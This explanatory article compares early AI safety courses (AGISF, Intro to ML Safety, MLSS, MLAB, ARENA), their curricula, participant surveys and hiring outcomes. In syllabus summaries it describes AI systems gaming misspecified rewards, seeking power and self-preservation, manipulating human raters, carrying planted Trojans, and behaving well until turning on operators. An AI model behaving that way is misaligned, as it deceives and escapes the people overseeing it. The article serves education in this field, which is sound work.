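# AGI Safety Fundamentals compared with Intro to ML Safety, MLAB and other early AI safety courses

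## The Cambridge reading course and why it was started

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2020, people in the field usually told newcomers to read the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers directly. The forum's posts were not arranged in an order suited to learning, beginners could not easily tell an important post from a half-finished idea, and each reader had to work out alone how the parts of the field fitted together. In conversations, researchers spent time explaining the same basics again and again, and people who were afraid of looking foolish were reluctant to approach them. Jamie Bernardi, who left a job in industry to do independent safety research, took four years to reach the front of the field. That experience persuaded Bernardi that the field needed a faster way in.

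The early AI safety courses appeared in 2021 and 2022. Most drew on the groups and funders of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. They all taught AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The organisers cared about alignment mainly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of tasks at or above human level. They feared that an AGI with the wrong goals would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the systems they had in mind were built with machine learning (ML), in which engineers build a program by fitting it to data. Deep learning does this with large neural networks.

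People can prepare for this work conceptually, mostly by reading and discussing the arguments about AI risk and the main research proposals, or technically, mostly by writing code to learn how to build, train and examine ML systems. How much of each a person needs depends on the research. A commenter on *How to get into AI safety research* thought that its reading list might be enough for some conceptual alignment work, but that other kinds would certainly require more ML. *Advice for Entering AI Safety Research* sorts the field by topic and skill into four clusters and places conceptual work close to deep learning, so many researchers will want both kinds of preparation. There was still a practical reason to teach them separately, since teaching someone ML takes weeks or months of full-time work and the Cambridge course took about five hours a week for eight weeks.

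The main programmes, in order of their start:

- January 2021: AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading and discussion course from EA Cambridge.
- Autumn 2021: SERI MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a mentored research programme from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which began with a paid six-week trial.
- January 2022: the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), three weeks of ML engineering announced in Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*; Redwood Research planned a second round for August.
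- Summer 2022: ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a paid programme for students, covered in the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*.
- August 2022: public release of Intro to ML Safety, the lecture course by Dan Hendrycks that MLSS had used; the Center for AI Safety offers it to students who already know deep learning.
- Later: the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London coding bootcamp that Callum McDougall founded on MLAB's model.

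### The discussion group

In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that read papers or blog posts and met to discuss them. Nobody had made clear whether members needed to know ML. Newcomers lacked the context to follow the discussion and did not come back. Experienced members learned little because they kept explaining the same basic ideas. The quality of a meeting depended on who attended, and even the regulars had large gaps in what they knew.

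In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed this with Richard Ngo, a PhD student at the university who had been an engineer on the AGI safety team at the AI company DeepMind. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. At first they had in mind little more than an onboarding course for the discussion group, and Ngo based the curriculum on what would have helped his younger self most.

They tried it out from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. The ten were split into two cohorts, small groups that take the course together. Ngo led one cohort for seven weeks, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger led the other. Choosing group leaders also meant that the participants could lead cohorts themselves in later rounds.

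An earlier project, RAISE, spent about two years trying to make an online AI safety course but closed without establishing itself. According to its founder's *RAISE post-mortem*, more than 80 volunteers signed up to write material, most stopped, and two funders eventually declined to pay for more. In November 2021 the founder, puzzled by the Cambridge course's success, concluded that money and senior staff explained it less than Ngo's decision to use existing readings, whereas RAISE had tried to write its own. In an early survey of courses and reading lists for Nonlinear, an alignment organisation, del Castillo, Leong and Woods recommended Ngo's curriculum to newcomers as shorter, more structured and broader than most.

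Not everyone in the field wanted such a course. Some researchers had taught themselves from the original papers and thought serious people would do the same. The organisers agreed that people who could do this were likely to make good researchers, but said that even very able readers lose a lot of time without a guide, and that a field eventually needs many people. Other critics feared that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers thought this worry was reasonable in the years before ChatGPT, when few people took AGI seriously. They replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, which is some reassurance, though applicants to a safety course would be likely to say so.

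### The summer 2021 round

The first open round began taking applications in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50. The organisers reported receiving 268 on one occasion and 258 on another, without explaining the difference, and suspected that pandemic lockdowns had contributed to the high number. The application form had open questions, such as what the applicant would like to learn about AI safety. Some people answered in a sentence and others at length. The organisers accepted 168 people, and later thought they had probably turned down good candidates because their answers were short.

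The organisers then matched participants with facilitators (the discussion leaders) in a way that addressed what had gone wrong in the discussion group. They ranked both by estimated knowledge of AI safety, ML expertise and career stage, then divided the ranking into blocks of 15 participants and assigned three facilitators of similar rank to each block. Everyone in a block entered their free hours in an online calendar, and an algorithm by Thomas Woodside searched for three weekly times that would each suit one facilitator and five participants. The calendar tool confused people outside the British time zone and did not work at all for those in India, so Erwan had to enter their hours by hand.

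Twenty-eight facilitators ran 33 cohorts of about five people each, with five facilitators taking two cohorts. By the organisers' rough categories, 11 of the 28 had the ML background of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a doctorate or professional standing in ML. The 15 who answered a later survey had read an average of 68% of the core readings before the course began. The organisers offered facilitators a one-hour workshop to practise handling a difficult discussion, and a written guide with prompts for each week.

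The course opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo for participants who knew little or no ML. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then joined their cohort for a 90-minute video call. Cohorts interested in AI governance, the study of policy and institutions for AI, replaced the last three weeks' readings with ones on that subject. Researchers also gave five talks, which drew around 30 people each. After the seven weeks, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project and then present it.

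### The 2022 syllabus

Ngo revised the curriculum after each round. In the 2022 version, Ngo wrote, "The curriculum doesn't aim to teach practical programming or machine learning skills," and pointed readers who mainly wanted those skills to a list of other courses. Participants needed some ease with basic statistics and mathematical notation, but no ML background. The first half broadly covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half covered proposals for technical solutions.

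After an optional week on the basics of ML, the course turned to what AGI is and why one might expect deep learning to lead to it. Week 2 was about how such a system could come to have the wrong goals, and it included some of the ideas that participants found hardest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a system to score better on a reward function that its designers have written. If the function fails to capture what the designers want, the system can earn a high score by doing something useless or harmful, which is called reward misspecification, or outer misalignment. Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, occurs when the system learns the wrong goal even though the function is right. Ngo explained in his notes that training uses the reward function to change the system, but the system does not use the function while it plays, say, a game of StarCraft. Its behaviour can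 therefore be driven by anything that went along with reward during training. Ngo compared this to human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced creatures that care about other things.

That week ended with instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that almost any goal gives an AGI reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and seek power. Week 3 covered ways misaligned AGI might lead to catastrophe, including a rapid "intelligence explosion" and slower routes that the researcher Paul Christiano had described.

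Week 4 covered training AI on human behaviour and human judgements. In behavioural cloning, a system learns to copy what people do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's output and the ratings determine its reward. Ngo noted a trade-off between the two methods. A system trained to copy people has little incentive to misbehave, but it is hard for it to surpass human ability. Feedback can reward good solutions that nobody had thought of, but it can also reward manipulating the raters. Week 5 covered tasks too complex for a person to evaluate as a whole. In iterated amplification, people split such a task into pieces they can check and use the combined answers to train a stronger system. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. Each cohort played a simple version of the debate game in its session.

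Week 6 covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Week 7 covered governance, careers and agent foundations, a mathematical line of research on how an AI embedded in the world should reason. A project followed, on which Ngo suggested spending at least ten hours. His ideas ranged from summarising a paper to looking for unknown properties of language models. One option for people with no ML experience was to train a neural network on a standard dataset. AGISF therefore offered some technical practice, but it was optional, came at the end, and relied on outside tutorials.

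### What participants reported

Of the 168 participants in summer 2021, about 120 (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Eighty-three completed the final survey, reporting that they spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, including calls. They rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10, the readings 7.5, the projects 6.6 and the exercises 5.7. Many valued the weekly call mainly because it made them do the reading.

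Of the respondents, 42% said they were now more concerned about the risks of future AI, 5% were less concerned, 49% reported no change and the rest were unsure. Those who were more concerned mentioned how few researchers worked on the problem and how few concrete paths to safety they could see. Those who were less concerned tended to say they understood the subject better and had noticed how much the researchers disagreed.

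The organisers also reported a 10% increase in participants' likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety, meaning a rise of about ten percentage points, from 57.5% to 68%. Participants gave both numbers after the course, the earlier one from memory. The organisers asked this way because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get in. But participants who had just enjoyed the course could easily misremember having been less keen beforehand, which would inflate the result.

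Half of the participants did not reply to the survey, and those who dropped out or disliked the course were probably over-represented among the non-respondents. There was also no comparison group, and participants already thought they were more likely than not to have a career in safety, so the survey cannot separate the course's effect from the effect two months of independent reading would have had on them.

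Better evidence came later, for the 2022 round. BlueDot Impact, the organisation that by then ran the course, had made 342 offers from 450 applications, at a cost of about £440 per student. It estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 its staff searched for the same people online and surveyed them, and found that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had wanted to work on AI safety when they applied. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot Impact believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

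This is a much more concrete measure than a satisfaction score, and BlueDot Impact was suitably modest in taking credit for only 20 people. If it was right about all 20, the round cost about £7,500 for each. But the count is the organisation's own judgement of its own course, and it covers two years in which ChatGPT appeared and openings in the field multiplied. Checking what the 108 rejected applicants went on to do would have given some idea of how many people were heading into safety work anyway. The count also didn't address the old worry about people going off to build AGI, since BlueDot Impact looked only for safety work. The organisation conceded that in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended or did the readings, so some of the 342 may have done very little of the course.

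### Complaints and changes

A few participants in 2021 found the readings "philosophical" or abstract and asked for more about current ML. The curriculum later moved in that direction. In late 2021 the main reading on inner misalignment was a theoretical paper by Hubinger and colleagues about "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. In the 2022 version Ngo replaced it with an experimental paper on reinforcement learning agents and made Hubinger's paper optional reading.

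Participants also often finished the course still confused about mesa-optimisers, inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification and debate. This is a serious complaint, since these ideas are central to the syllabus and the course's whole purpose was conceptual. The organisers considered adding a survey to test understanding of particular concepts. Ngo told later participants that most people find some of the concepts confusing and that the discussions were meant to clear them up, which is reasonable but relies heavily on the facilitator.

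The lack of counterarguments proved harder to fix. In November 2021 a participant from the pilot objected that the required readings for week 2 now assumed that an AGI would have large-scale goals, which had been one of the more useful assumptions to question. Ngo agreed and made room for part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that examines the assumption. By the 2022 version Carlsmith's report was optional again. That version did include doubts about the case for risk, but mostly in further reading and discussion prompts, such as one about how the prediction of transformative AGI might turn out to be false. When Clifford asked for reflections on the course in *Thread*, on an effective altruism forum, one later participant wished for more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk. Another had hoped for arguments on both sides but found few, and so had not changed their mind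 much. A third worried that some of the approaches looked outdated. An organiser thanked them and said the team was working on improvements. The complaint about one-sidedness also limits what the survey can show, because a rise in concern among people who have read mainly one side is weak evidence that the case is strong.

The course also had organisational problems. Some cohorts thrived, but others lost almost all their participants. For the next round, the organisers wrote a more explicit application form, offered facilitators an £800 stipend, and planned to move people out of failing cohorts. Participants also skipped the exercises because facilitators never brought them up. By 2024, BlueDot Impact had set more demanding exercises before each session and designed activities for the calls.

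The format was also quite flexible. A small group with ties to Harvard's effective altruism society covered weeks 1 to 7 in three days, from 17 to 19 June 2022. If Ngo's curriculum allowed 20 minutes for a reading, they skimmed it for four and discussed it for nine. They planned to work until six each evening but were worn out by about three. All five who stayed to the end said they had got what they wanted. However, they had all encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and the organisers doubted that people would remember much of what they had crammed.

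### BlueDot Impact

In late 2022 the people who ran AGISF left EA Cambridge to form a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, so that they could work only on courses. Their next round, from February to April 2023, kept Ngo's curriculum and the usual format of eight weeks plus a project. BlueDot Impact said it most wanted software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds. The course was still called AGI Safety Fundamentals. It later became AI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact dropped that name when it merged its separate course websites into one. Student groups still use the name. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work outside the meetings.

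As of late 2026, BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists a staff of 20, headquarters in San Francisco, $71 million raised and more than 10,000 people trained. BlueDot now runs several courses instead of one. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course that people of any background can take over five days or five weeks. Each unit has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video discussion among about eight people. The format is much the same as in 2021, but with larger groups and more writing.

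BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is the closest course to Ngo's alignment syllabus. It takes 30 hours and covers human feedback, interpretability, tests of dangerous behaviour and methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Applicants should already understand roughly how companies train language models, and a two-hour introduction covers this for those who do not. Participants still learn through reading and discussion. Those who want to produce something technical can go on to a separate 30-hour project course, which requires coding experience. BlueDot Impact also teaches AI governance and biosecurity.

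BlueDot Impact has also expanded beyond online courses. Its *Programs* include an eight-week residential fellowship in San Francisco, a one-week program for would-be founders and an AI security bootcamp. Its *Grants* provide up to $200,000 to people changing careers or starting projects, whether or not they have taken one of its courses.

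## Intro to ML Safety: lectures, papers and graded assignments

AGISF left coding to an optional project at the end. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, spent eight months making Intro to ML Safety, which had coding assignments throughout and was released in August 2022. The forum post *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) called AGISF the best resource for a conceptual overview. But it said that no course yet taught empirical safety research, in which people test ideas by experimenting on ML systems, or had the lectures, readings and assignments that would make it easier for a university to adopt. Perhaps most importantly, according to the post, most existing material assumed a reader who was unusually open to the idea that AI poses an existential risk, and many of the ML researchers the course's makers wanted to bring in were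 not.

This probably explains the order of the course. The first lecture mentions existential hazards, but the full arguments come at the end, after research topics that an engineer might care about for other reasons. The Center for AI Safety also left out research areas that did not yet involve experiments on ML systems, even ones it thought valuable. The course therefore omits agent foundations, which AGISF covered in its last week.

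### The seven parts

The first part, background, consists of an introduction and a review of deep learning, with one written and one programming assignment.

The second part, hazard analysis, borrows ideas from industries with long experience of accidents. It breaks risk down like this:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

*Summary of ML Safety Course*, by an oil and gas engineer who took the course, explains the terms with the example of flu. The hazard is the flu itself, measured by how common and how severe it is. Exposure is how often a person meets possible carriers, and vulnerability is higher for someone who is old or in poor health. The course teaches that alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Students also learn the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers of protection together stop most accidents. They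 learn its main weakness too, that it treats an accident as a simple chain of causes. Another lecture is about black swans, extreme events with little or no precedent. A written assignment tests the material.

Robustness means that a system still behaves acceptably when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake a cat for something else by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The simplest attack in the lectures calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases it. A stronger attack repeats this in several steps while keeping the total change within a limit. In adversarial training, engineers train the classifier on the altered pictures so that it learns to classify them correctly. Students program several of these methods. The Center teaches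 them because reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters when companies train AI on human feedback, come under similar pressure. The system being trained is rewarded whenever it finds an output that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Monitoring means spotting hazards early and limiting exposure to them. The lectures cover anomaly detection, ways of looking inside a network, and calibration, which means that answers a model gives a 70% probability should be right about 70% of the time. They also cover Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data and later triggers with a particular input. The Center was interested in Trojans mainly because methods for finding them might also detect an AI that behaves well until it suddenly turns on its operators. The course includes programming assignments on anomalies and Trojans.

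The course uses "alignment" more narrowly than AGISF did, for only one of its seven parts, which is about reducing the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. One lecture in this part distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model is honest if its output matches what it represents internally, and truthful if its output is correct, so an honest model can still be wrong. Another lecture is about teaching models ethical theories, and students then look for inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics. Some of AGISF's central topics were missing at first. The lecture on power-seeking was not ready in August 2022 because there was little experimental work to draw on, and mesa-optimisation was also left for a later lecture.

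Systemic safety means using AI to help society cope with AI, for example through better forecasting, stronger defences against cyberattacks and cooperation between AI systems. The seventh part covers the arguments that AI poses an existential risk, specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and how to do safety research without making AI more capable. In a final reflection, students evaluate the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

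In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the same engineer liked the course's grounding in real safety engineering but found its existential risk arguments thin and doubted that methods for image classifiers would carry over to much more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who had helped make the course, agreed that rotating images would not align an AGI but thought such work could still teach researchers what robustness in general requires. That is a reasonable defence of the topic, but students have to take the connection largely on trust. The engineer also suspected that making a classifier robust was just another way of making it more capable. Woodside answered this objection better, pointing out that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

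### A worked example of anomaly detection

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. It gives each photograph three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]

For one photograph the scores are (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the highest probability is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. For another, the scores are (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) and the highest probability is only about 0.40. If the operator sets a threshold of 0.7, the second photograph falls below it and a person checks it. Anomaly scores are usually higher for stranger inputs. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives anomaly scores of 0.06 and 0.60, and the threshold becomes 0.3.

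*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method because correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher top probability. The method requires no extra training, but a network can also give a high top probability to an input unlike anything in its training data. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so (104, 101, 100) gives the same top probability as (4, 1, 0), 0.94, even though such large scores might be a sign that the input is unusual.

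The threshold matters too, since a stricter one catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The lectures therefore teach a measure called AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper was optional reading in a later version of the course. According to *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the anomaly detection paper that MLSS students had to read described a newer method called virtual-logit matching. This method adds a score for "none of the above", which rises when the network's internal features look unlike those of its training data. Newer methods have beaten the 2016 baseline at finding unfamiliar inputs, but *MLSN 8*, an issue of an ML safety newsletter,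 reported that nothing had beaten it at finding inputs that the classifier has probably got wrong.

### Three ways to take the course

Anyone can work through the lectures, slides and assignments online for free. The Center for AI Safety also ran an eight-week version with a discussion leader, starting in September 2022. It asked participants for at least five hours a week: about one hour of recorded lectures, one or two of reading, one or two of written assignments and one of discussion. This was about as much time as AGISF took, but applicants needed to know deep learning and some calculus, along with either linear algebra or statistics. The program had an introductory track for people new to AI safety and an advanced track for those who already understood the arguments about existential risk. Participants who could legally work in the United States received $1,000 for finishing.

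For the next round, in early 2023, the stipend fell to $500. The organisers told applicants that the course had little overlap with AGISF, so people could benefit from it whether or not they had taken AGISF. In a comment on the Center for AI Safety's *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, someone who had helped design the course recommended AGISF for learning about many conceptual research directions, MLAB for engineering skills, and Intro to ML Safety for learning about the latest research and how to read papers.

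MLSS, the third version, was for students who did not yet know ML, and took 30 to 40 hours a week. Students spent two weeks on ML with lectures from MIT, then three weeks on deep learning, mostly with lectures from the University of Michigan. Hendrycks's safety course took the next three weeks, only about a third of the programme. An optional project followed.

MLSS also included a fair amount of conceptual preparation. In the first week, students watched a popular documentary about AI and investigated one of its claims. In week 5, they read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and discussed statements such as "Power-seeking is just an anthropomorphism." For most of the research papers, they had to summarise every section and describe a significant strength or weakness that the paper did not mention.

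### The summer of 2022

More than 450 people applied to MLSS, and the organisers admitted just over 100, mostly undergraduates. Sixty-three graduated and 41 dropped out. Graduates received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. Most said they could not or would not have taken part without the money, but only five said it was their main reason for joining.

Students had to pass all but two of the assignments, usually with a mark of at least 70%, and could resubmit work that failed. Teaching assistants graded everything and held 16 office hours a week. Students found the programming assignments difficult but useful, and particularly liked the paper summaries, which made research seem less intimidating. The discussions went less well because there were too few assistants to lead small groups, and some students found themselves in breakout rooms where everyone else had their camera off.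 Woodside, who managed MLSS, decided that any future discussions would need a facilitator, as in AGISF.

The workload was the biggest problem. Among graduates, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the programme and 78% more than 20. Applicants had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours available, but many assumed this was an exaggeration. The deep learning part moved too fast, and students who fell behind on it spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. Woodside later recommended dropping the general ML part to make room.

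Among those who dropped out, 13 mentioned personal, family or health reasons, 12 wanted to spend the time on something else and 8 found the work harder or slower than expected. Women's odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times those of men. Woodside regretted not following up more with students who were falling behind, especially women.

Grading students' work and paying them on completion gave them an incentive to cheat as well as to keep going. The organisers suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and eight of the 41 dropouts had plagiarised. At least two people seemed to have enrolled just to copy the assignments and collect the stipend. But struggling students plagiarised more often, and Woodside thought strict deadlines had made this worse, because students did not know that staff would nearly always grant an extension if asked.

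All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey, which was required for their final payment. Forty-four said MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. This avoids the low response rate of the AGISF survey, but the 41 people who left did not take part, and they may well have been less enthusiastic. Ninety per cent of graduates had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before they started, so the result is weak evidence about the sceptical ML researchers whom the course's makers hoped to reach. Woodside wished the programme had included more counterarguments to AI risk, and a lack of them was also a common complaint about AGISF.

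### Whether a reading course helped

MLSS provided a rare chance to see whether conceptual preparation helps people during technical training. Of the graduates, 29% had already completed AGISF or a similar reading group. Woodside used a linear regression to test whether students' backgrounds predicted their grades, and found no significant relationship between grades and having done a reading group.

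The reading groups may still have helped. Twenty-nine per cent of 63 is only about 18 people. A simple comparison with the other 45, at the usual 5% significance level, would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference in average grades only if it were at least about 0.8 standard deviations. That is a large effect, and the test could easily miss a smaller but worthwhile one.

The regression also covered only graduates. If reading groups had helped weaker students stay in the programme, those students could have lowered the group's average grade and hidden a real benefit. Woodside checked for this indirectly and found that previous reading courses did not predict who dropped out, but the numbers were small there too.

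The grades were also a poor test because most of the programme was ML and deep learning, which AGISF was not meant to teach, and because resubmission pushed marks closer together. Students who had already taken an online ML course did not get significantly better grades either, so the grades were unlikely to show a benefit from studying a different subject. Separate marks for the written work on safety would have been more informative.

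### The course in 2026

The materials are still available, but the taught course seems to have stopped. The Center for AI Safety advertised another round for June to August 2023, with five to ten hours of work a week. Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course* has a copy of the course site from March 2026, which still includes the lectures, the assignments and a form for people interested in "the next semester". However, Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* lists the last change to the site's code as almost two years old. By then the Center had renamed hazard analysis "safety engineering" and alignment "control".

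The Center for AI Safety now teaches a broader audience. Its online course *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and took about five hours a week. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson invited political scientists and international relations specialists to apply. The Center's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) funds scholars in fields such as law and economics to spend three months on their own research.

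## MLAB and ARENA: learning by writing code

Students on Intro to ML Safety wrote code to practise what they had learned from lectures and papers. MLAB participants learned mainly by writing code. They programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, in addition to lectures and readings. They built small pieces of ML systems from scratch and soon found out whether each piece worked.

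Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, two organisations in Berkeley, California, planned the first round of MLAB for about 20 people in January 2022. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, which does alignment research, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The organisers paid for travel, housing and food, and gave each participant a computer already set up for ML.

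In *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022), Shlegeris and Max Nadeau described how the first round had gone. Participants had to be strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied maths. Shlegeris preferred small exercises to reading papers or reproducing whole papers because people learn much faster with quick feedback. Someone who spends a month reproducing a paper and gets the wrong result may have no idea which of a hundred steps went wrong, whereas an exercise on one layer of a network leaves only that layer to check.

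### A worked exercise

An example much smaller than anything on the curriculum shows what this is like. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. Take a model with one weight *w* that multiplies its input *x* and tries to hit a target *t*:

loss = (wx − t)²

If w = 2, x = 3 and t = 5, the output is 6. That is 1 too high, so the loss is 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes:

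gradient = 2x(wx − t) = 2 × 3 × (6 − 5) = 6

The gradient is positive, so reducing the weight will lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94. The output is now 5.82 and the loss has fallen to 0.82², or about 0.67. Ten of these steps reduce the loss to about 0.02. A step size of 0.2 would overshoot, changing the weight to 0.8 and raising the loss to 6.76.

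A participant who has written a program to calculate the gradient can check it by raising *w* from 2 to 2.001 and seeing how the loss changes. The loss rises from 1 to about 1.006, which is about six times the change in *w*, so a gradient of 6 is correct. If they had forgotten to multiply by *x*, the program would have given 2, and they would have caught the mistake within a minute.

Large networks have billions of weights, and a method called backpropagation finds all their gradients by working backwards from the loss. In the example, the squaring step contributes a factor of 2 × 1 and the multiplication step a factor of 3, which multiply to give 6. MLAB participants wrote their own simple version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, focusing on the part that does backpropagation.

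### The January 2022 schedule

Before the bootcamp, participants practised calculating with arrays of numbers in PyTorch. In week 1 they used it to write a renderer, a program that calculates what a scene looks like. Then they built ResNet, a well-known image classifier, writing every layer themselves and loading the weights from a trained copy. This tests the code well, since the network will recognise pictures without further training if the layers are right, but probably won't if one is wrong. They also implemented interpretability techniques on the ResNet, wrote several versions of gradient descent, and searched for good training settings. On an optional day they wrote code to run directly on graphics chips and compared its speed with PyTorch's.

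Week 2 covered transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Participants built BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and loaded the original model's weights into their version. They then built GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word, and wrote a search method that tracks several possible continuations of a text at once. They trained BERT further to classify text and GPT-2 to imitate a particular collection of writing. They also studied GPT-2 with interpretability techniques and learned to split training data across several processors.

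In week 3, participants learned how to split a model that is too big for one chip, either by giving each chip some of the layers or by splitting individual layers across chips. They then implemented two standard approaches to reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring, while policy gradient methods increase the probability of actions that led to reward. Participants also applied reinforcement learning to language models and did more work on transformer interpretability. An optional day covered eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In an optional fourth week, participants did projects and asked alignment researchers questions.

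### Why there was so little about alignment

Respondents to the final survey were surprised that the main curriculum did not cover alignment more. Shlegeris reasoned that alignment research on ML systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so participants might as well study the systems first and apply what they learned to alignment later. Shlegeris made a partial exception for interpretability, which seemed a good way to understand the systems and useful for many kinds of research.

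This is a sensible way to plan three weeks of engineering, but it leaves participants to learn elsewhere which problems are worth working on. MLAB had question sessions and a lot of casual conversation about alignment, which probably helped, but neither replaces a syllabus. The skills MLAB taught are also useful for making AI more capable, and Shlegeris thought the best curriculum for ML jobs outside Redwood would not look very different. MLAB therefore had to rely on selection, and strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism.

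### Who got hired

Twenty-eight people took part in the first round. Redwood hired three of them and three teaching assistants. It also offered a job to a fourth participant, who chose a job in effective altruism outside alignment. Four offers is a lot, given that about two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, which left only about nine who could.

The hires are good evidence that MLAB worked as a recruitment exercise. Redwood's staff had spent weeks with these people and were willing to pay their salaries, which is stronger evidence than a high score on a feedback form. The hires are much weaker evidence that MLAB made people employable. Redwood used tests and interviews to select participants from a much larger pool of applicants, so some may have been good enough to hire before they arrived. The teaching assistants were there to teach, so hiring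 them is even weaker evidence of what participants learned. Redwood had also built the curriculum around skills it wanted, and other employers might have judged the same people differently.

### Three ways to teach interpretability

AGISF, Intro to ML Safety and MLAB all covered interpretability but taught it differently. In the 2022 version of AGISF, Ngo assigned about an hour and a half of reading on what individual neurons respond to, how groups of neurons build up more complex features, and what a chess program had learned about human chess concepts. Participants then discussed whether they believed the researchers' claims. In one exercise, they had to design, but not run, an experiment to find out whether training a network to lose an undesirable trait had only made the trait harder to detect.

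Intro to ML Safety had lectures on interpretability and a programming assignment on the related problem of Trojans. At MLAB, participants implemented interpretability techniques themselves, first on ResNet and then on GPT-2.

Someone who has only done the reading would struggle to produce interpretability results, and MLAB was clearly better preparation for a job that involves producing them. But a technique may give a convincing picture of a network and still fail to detect what matters for safety. Ngo's exercise raises this problem, which a participant could easily miss while getting the code to work.

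### Copies of MLAB

Redwood Research planned the second round of MLAB, in August 2022, for about 40 people. It planned to teach transformer interpretability more systematically than in the first round because its staff had been researching the subject. Redwood has no plans for a third round but shares the curriculum on request.

Other groups soon ran their own versions of MLAB. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub based the two-week Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB) on it. The January 2023 round had 125 applicants for 20 places, and another round ran from 26 March to 8 April. Unlike MLAB, CaMLAB openly invited people with no experience of ML, though they had to know Python and basic linear algebra and do 12 to 24 hours of preparation. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* describes a version for just under ten people, also cut to two weeks, that kept the exercises on rendering,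 ResNet and backpropagation.

*ML4G 2.0*, the materials for ML for Good's bootcamp, draws on both MLAB and ARENA. The organisers thought those two focused mainly on engineering, so they added many more workshops on strategy, governance and conceptual AI safety.

ARENA became the best known of MLAB's successors. In a report on its second round, in 2023, O'Rourke and ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote that the curriculum drew on MLAB and a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, as well as feedback from ARENA's first round. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall thanked everyone who had worked on either round of MLAB "because those exercises underpin most of the first chapter". Much of the later material came from elsewhere, including several sections on transformers that build on tutorials by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

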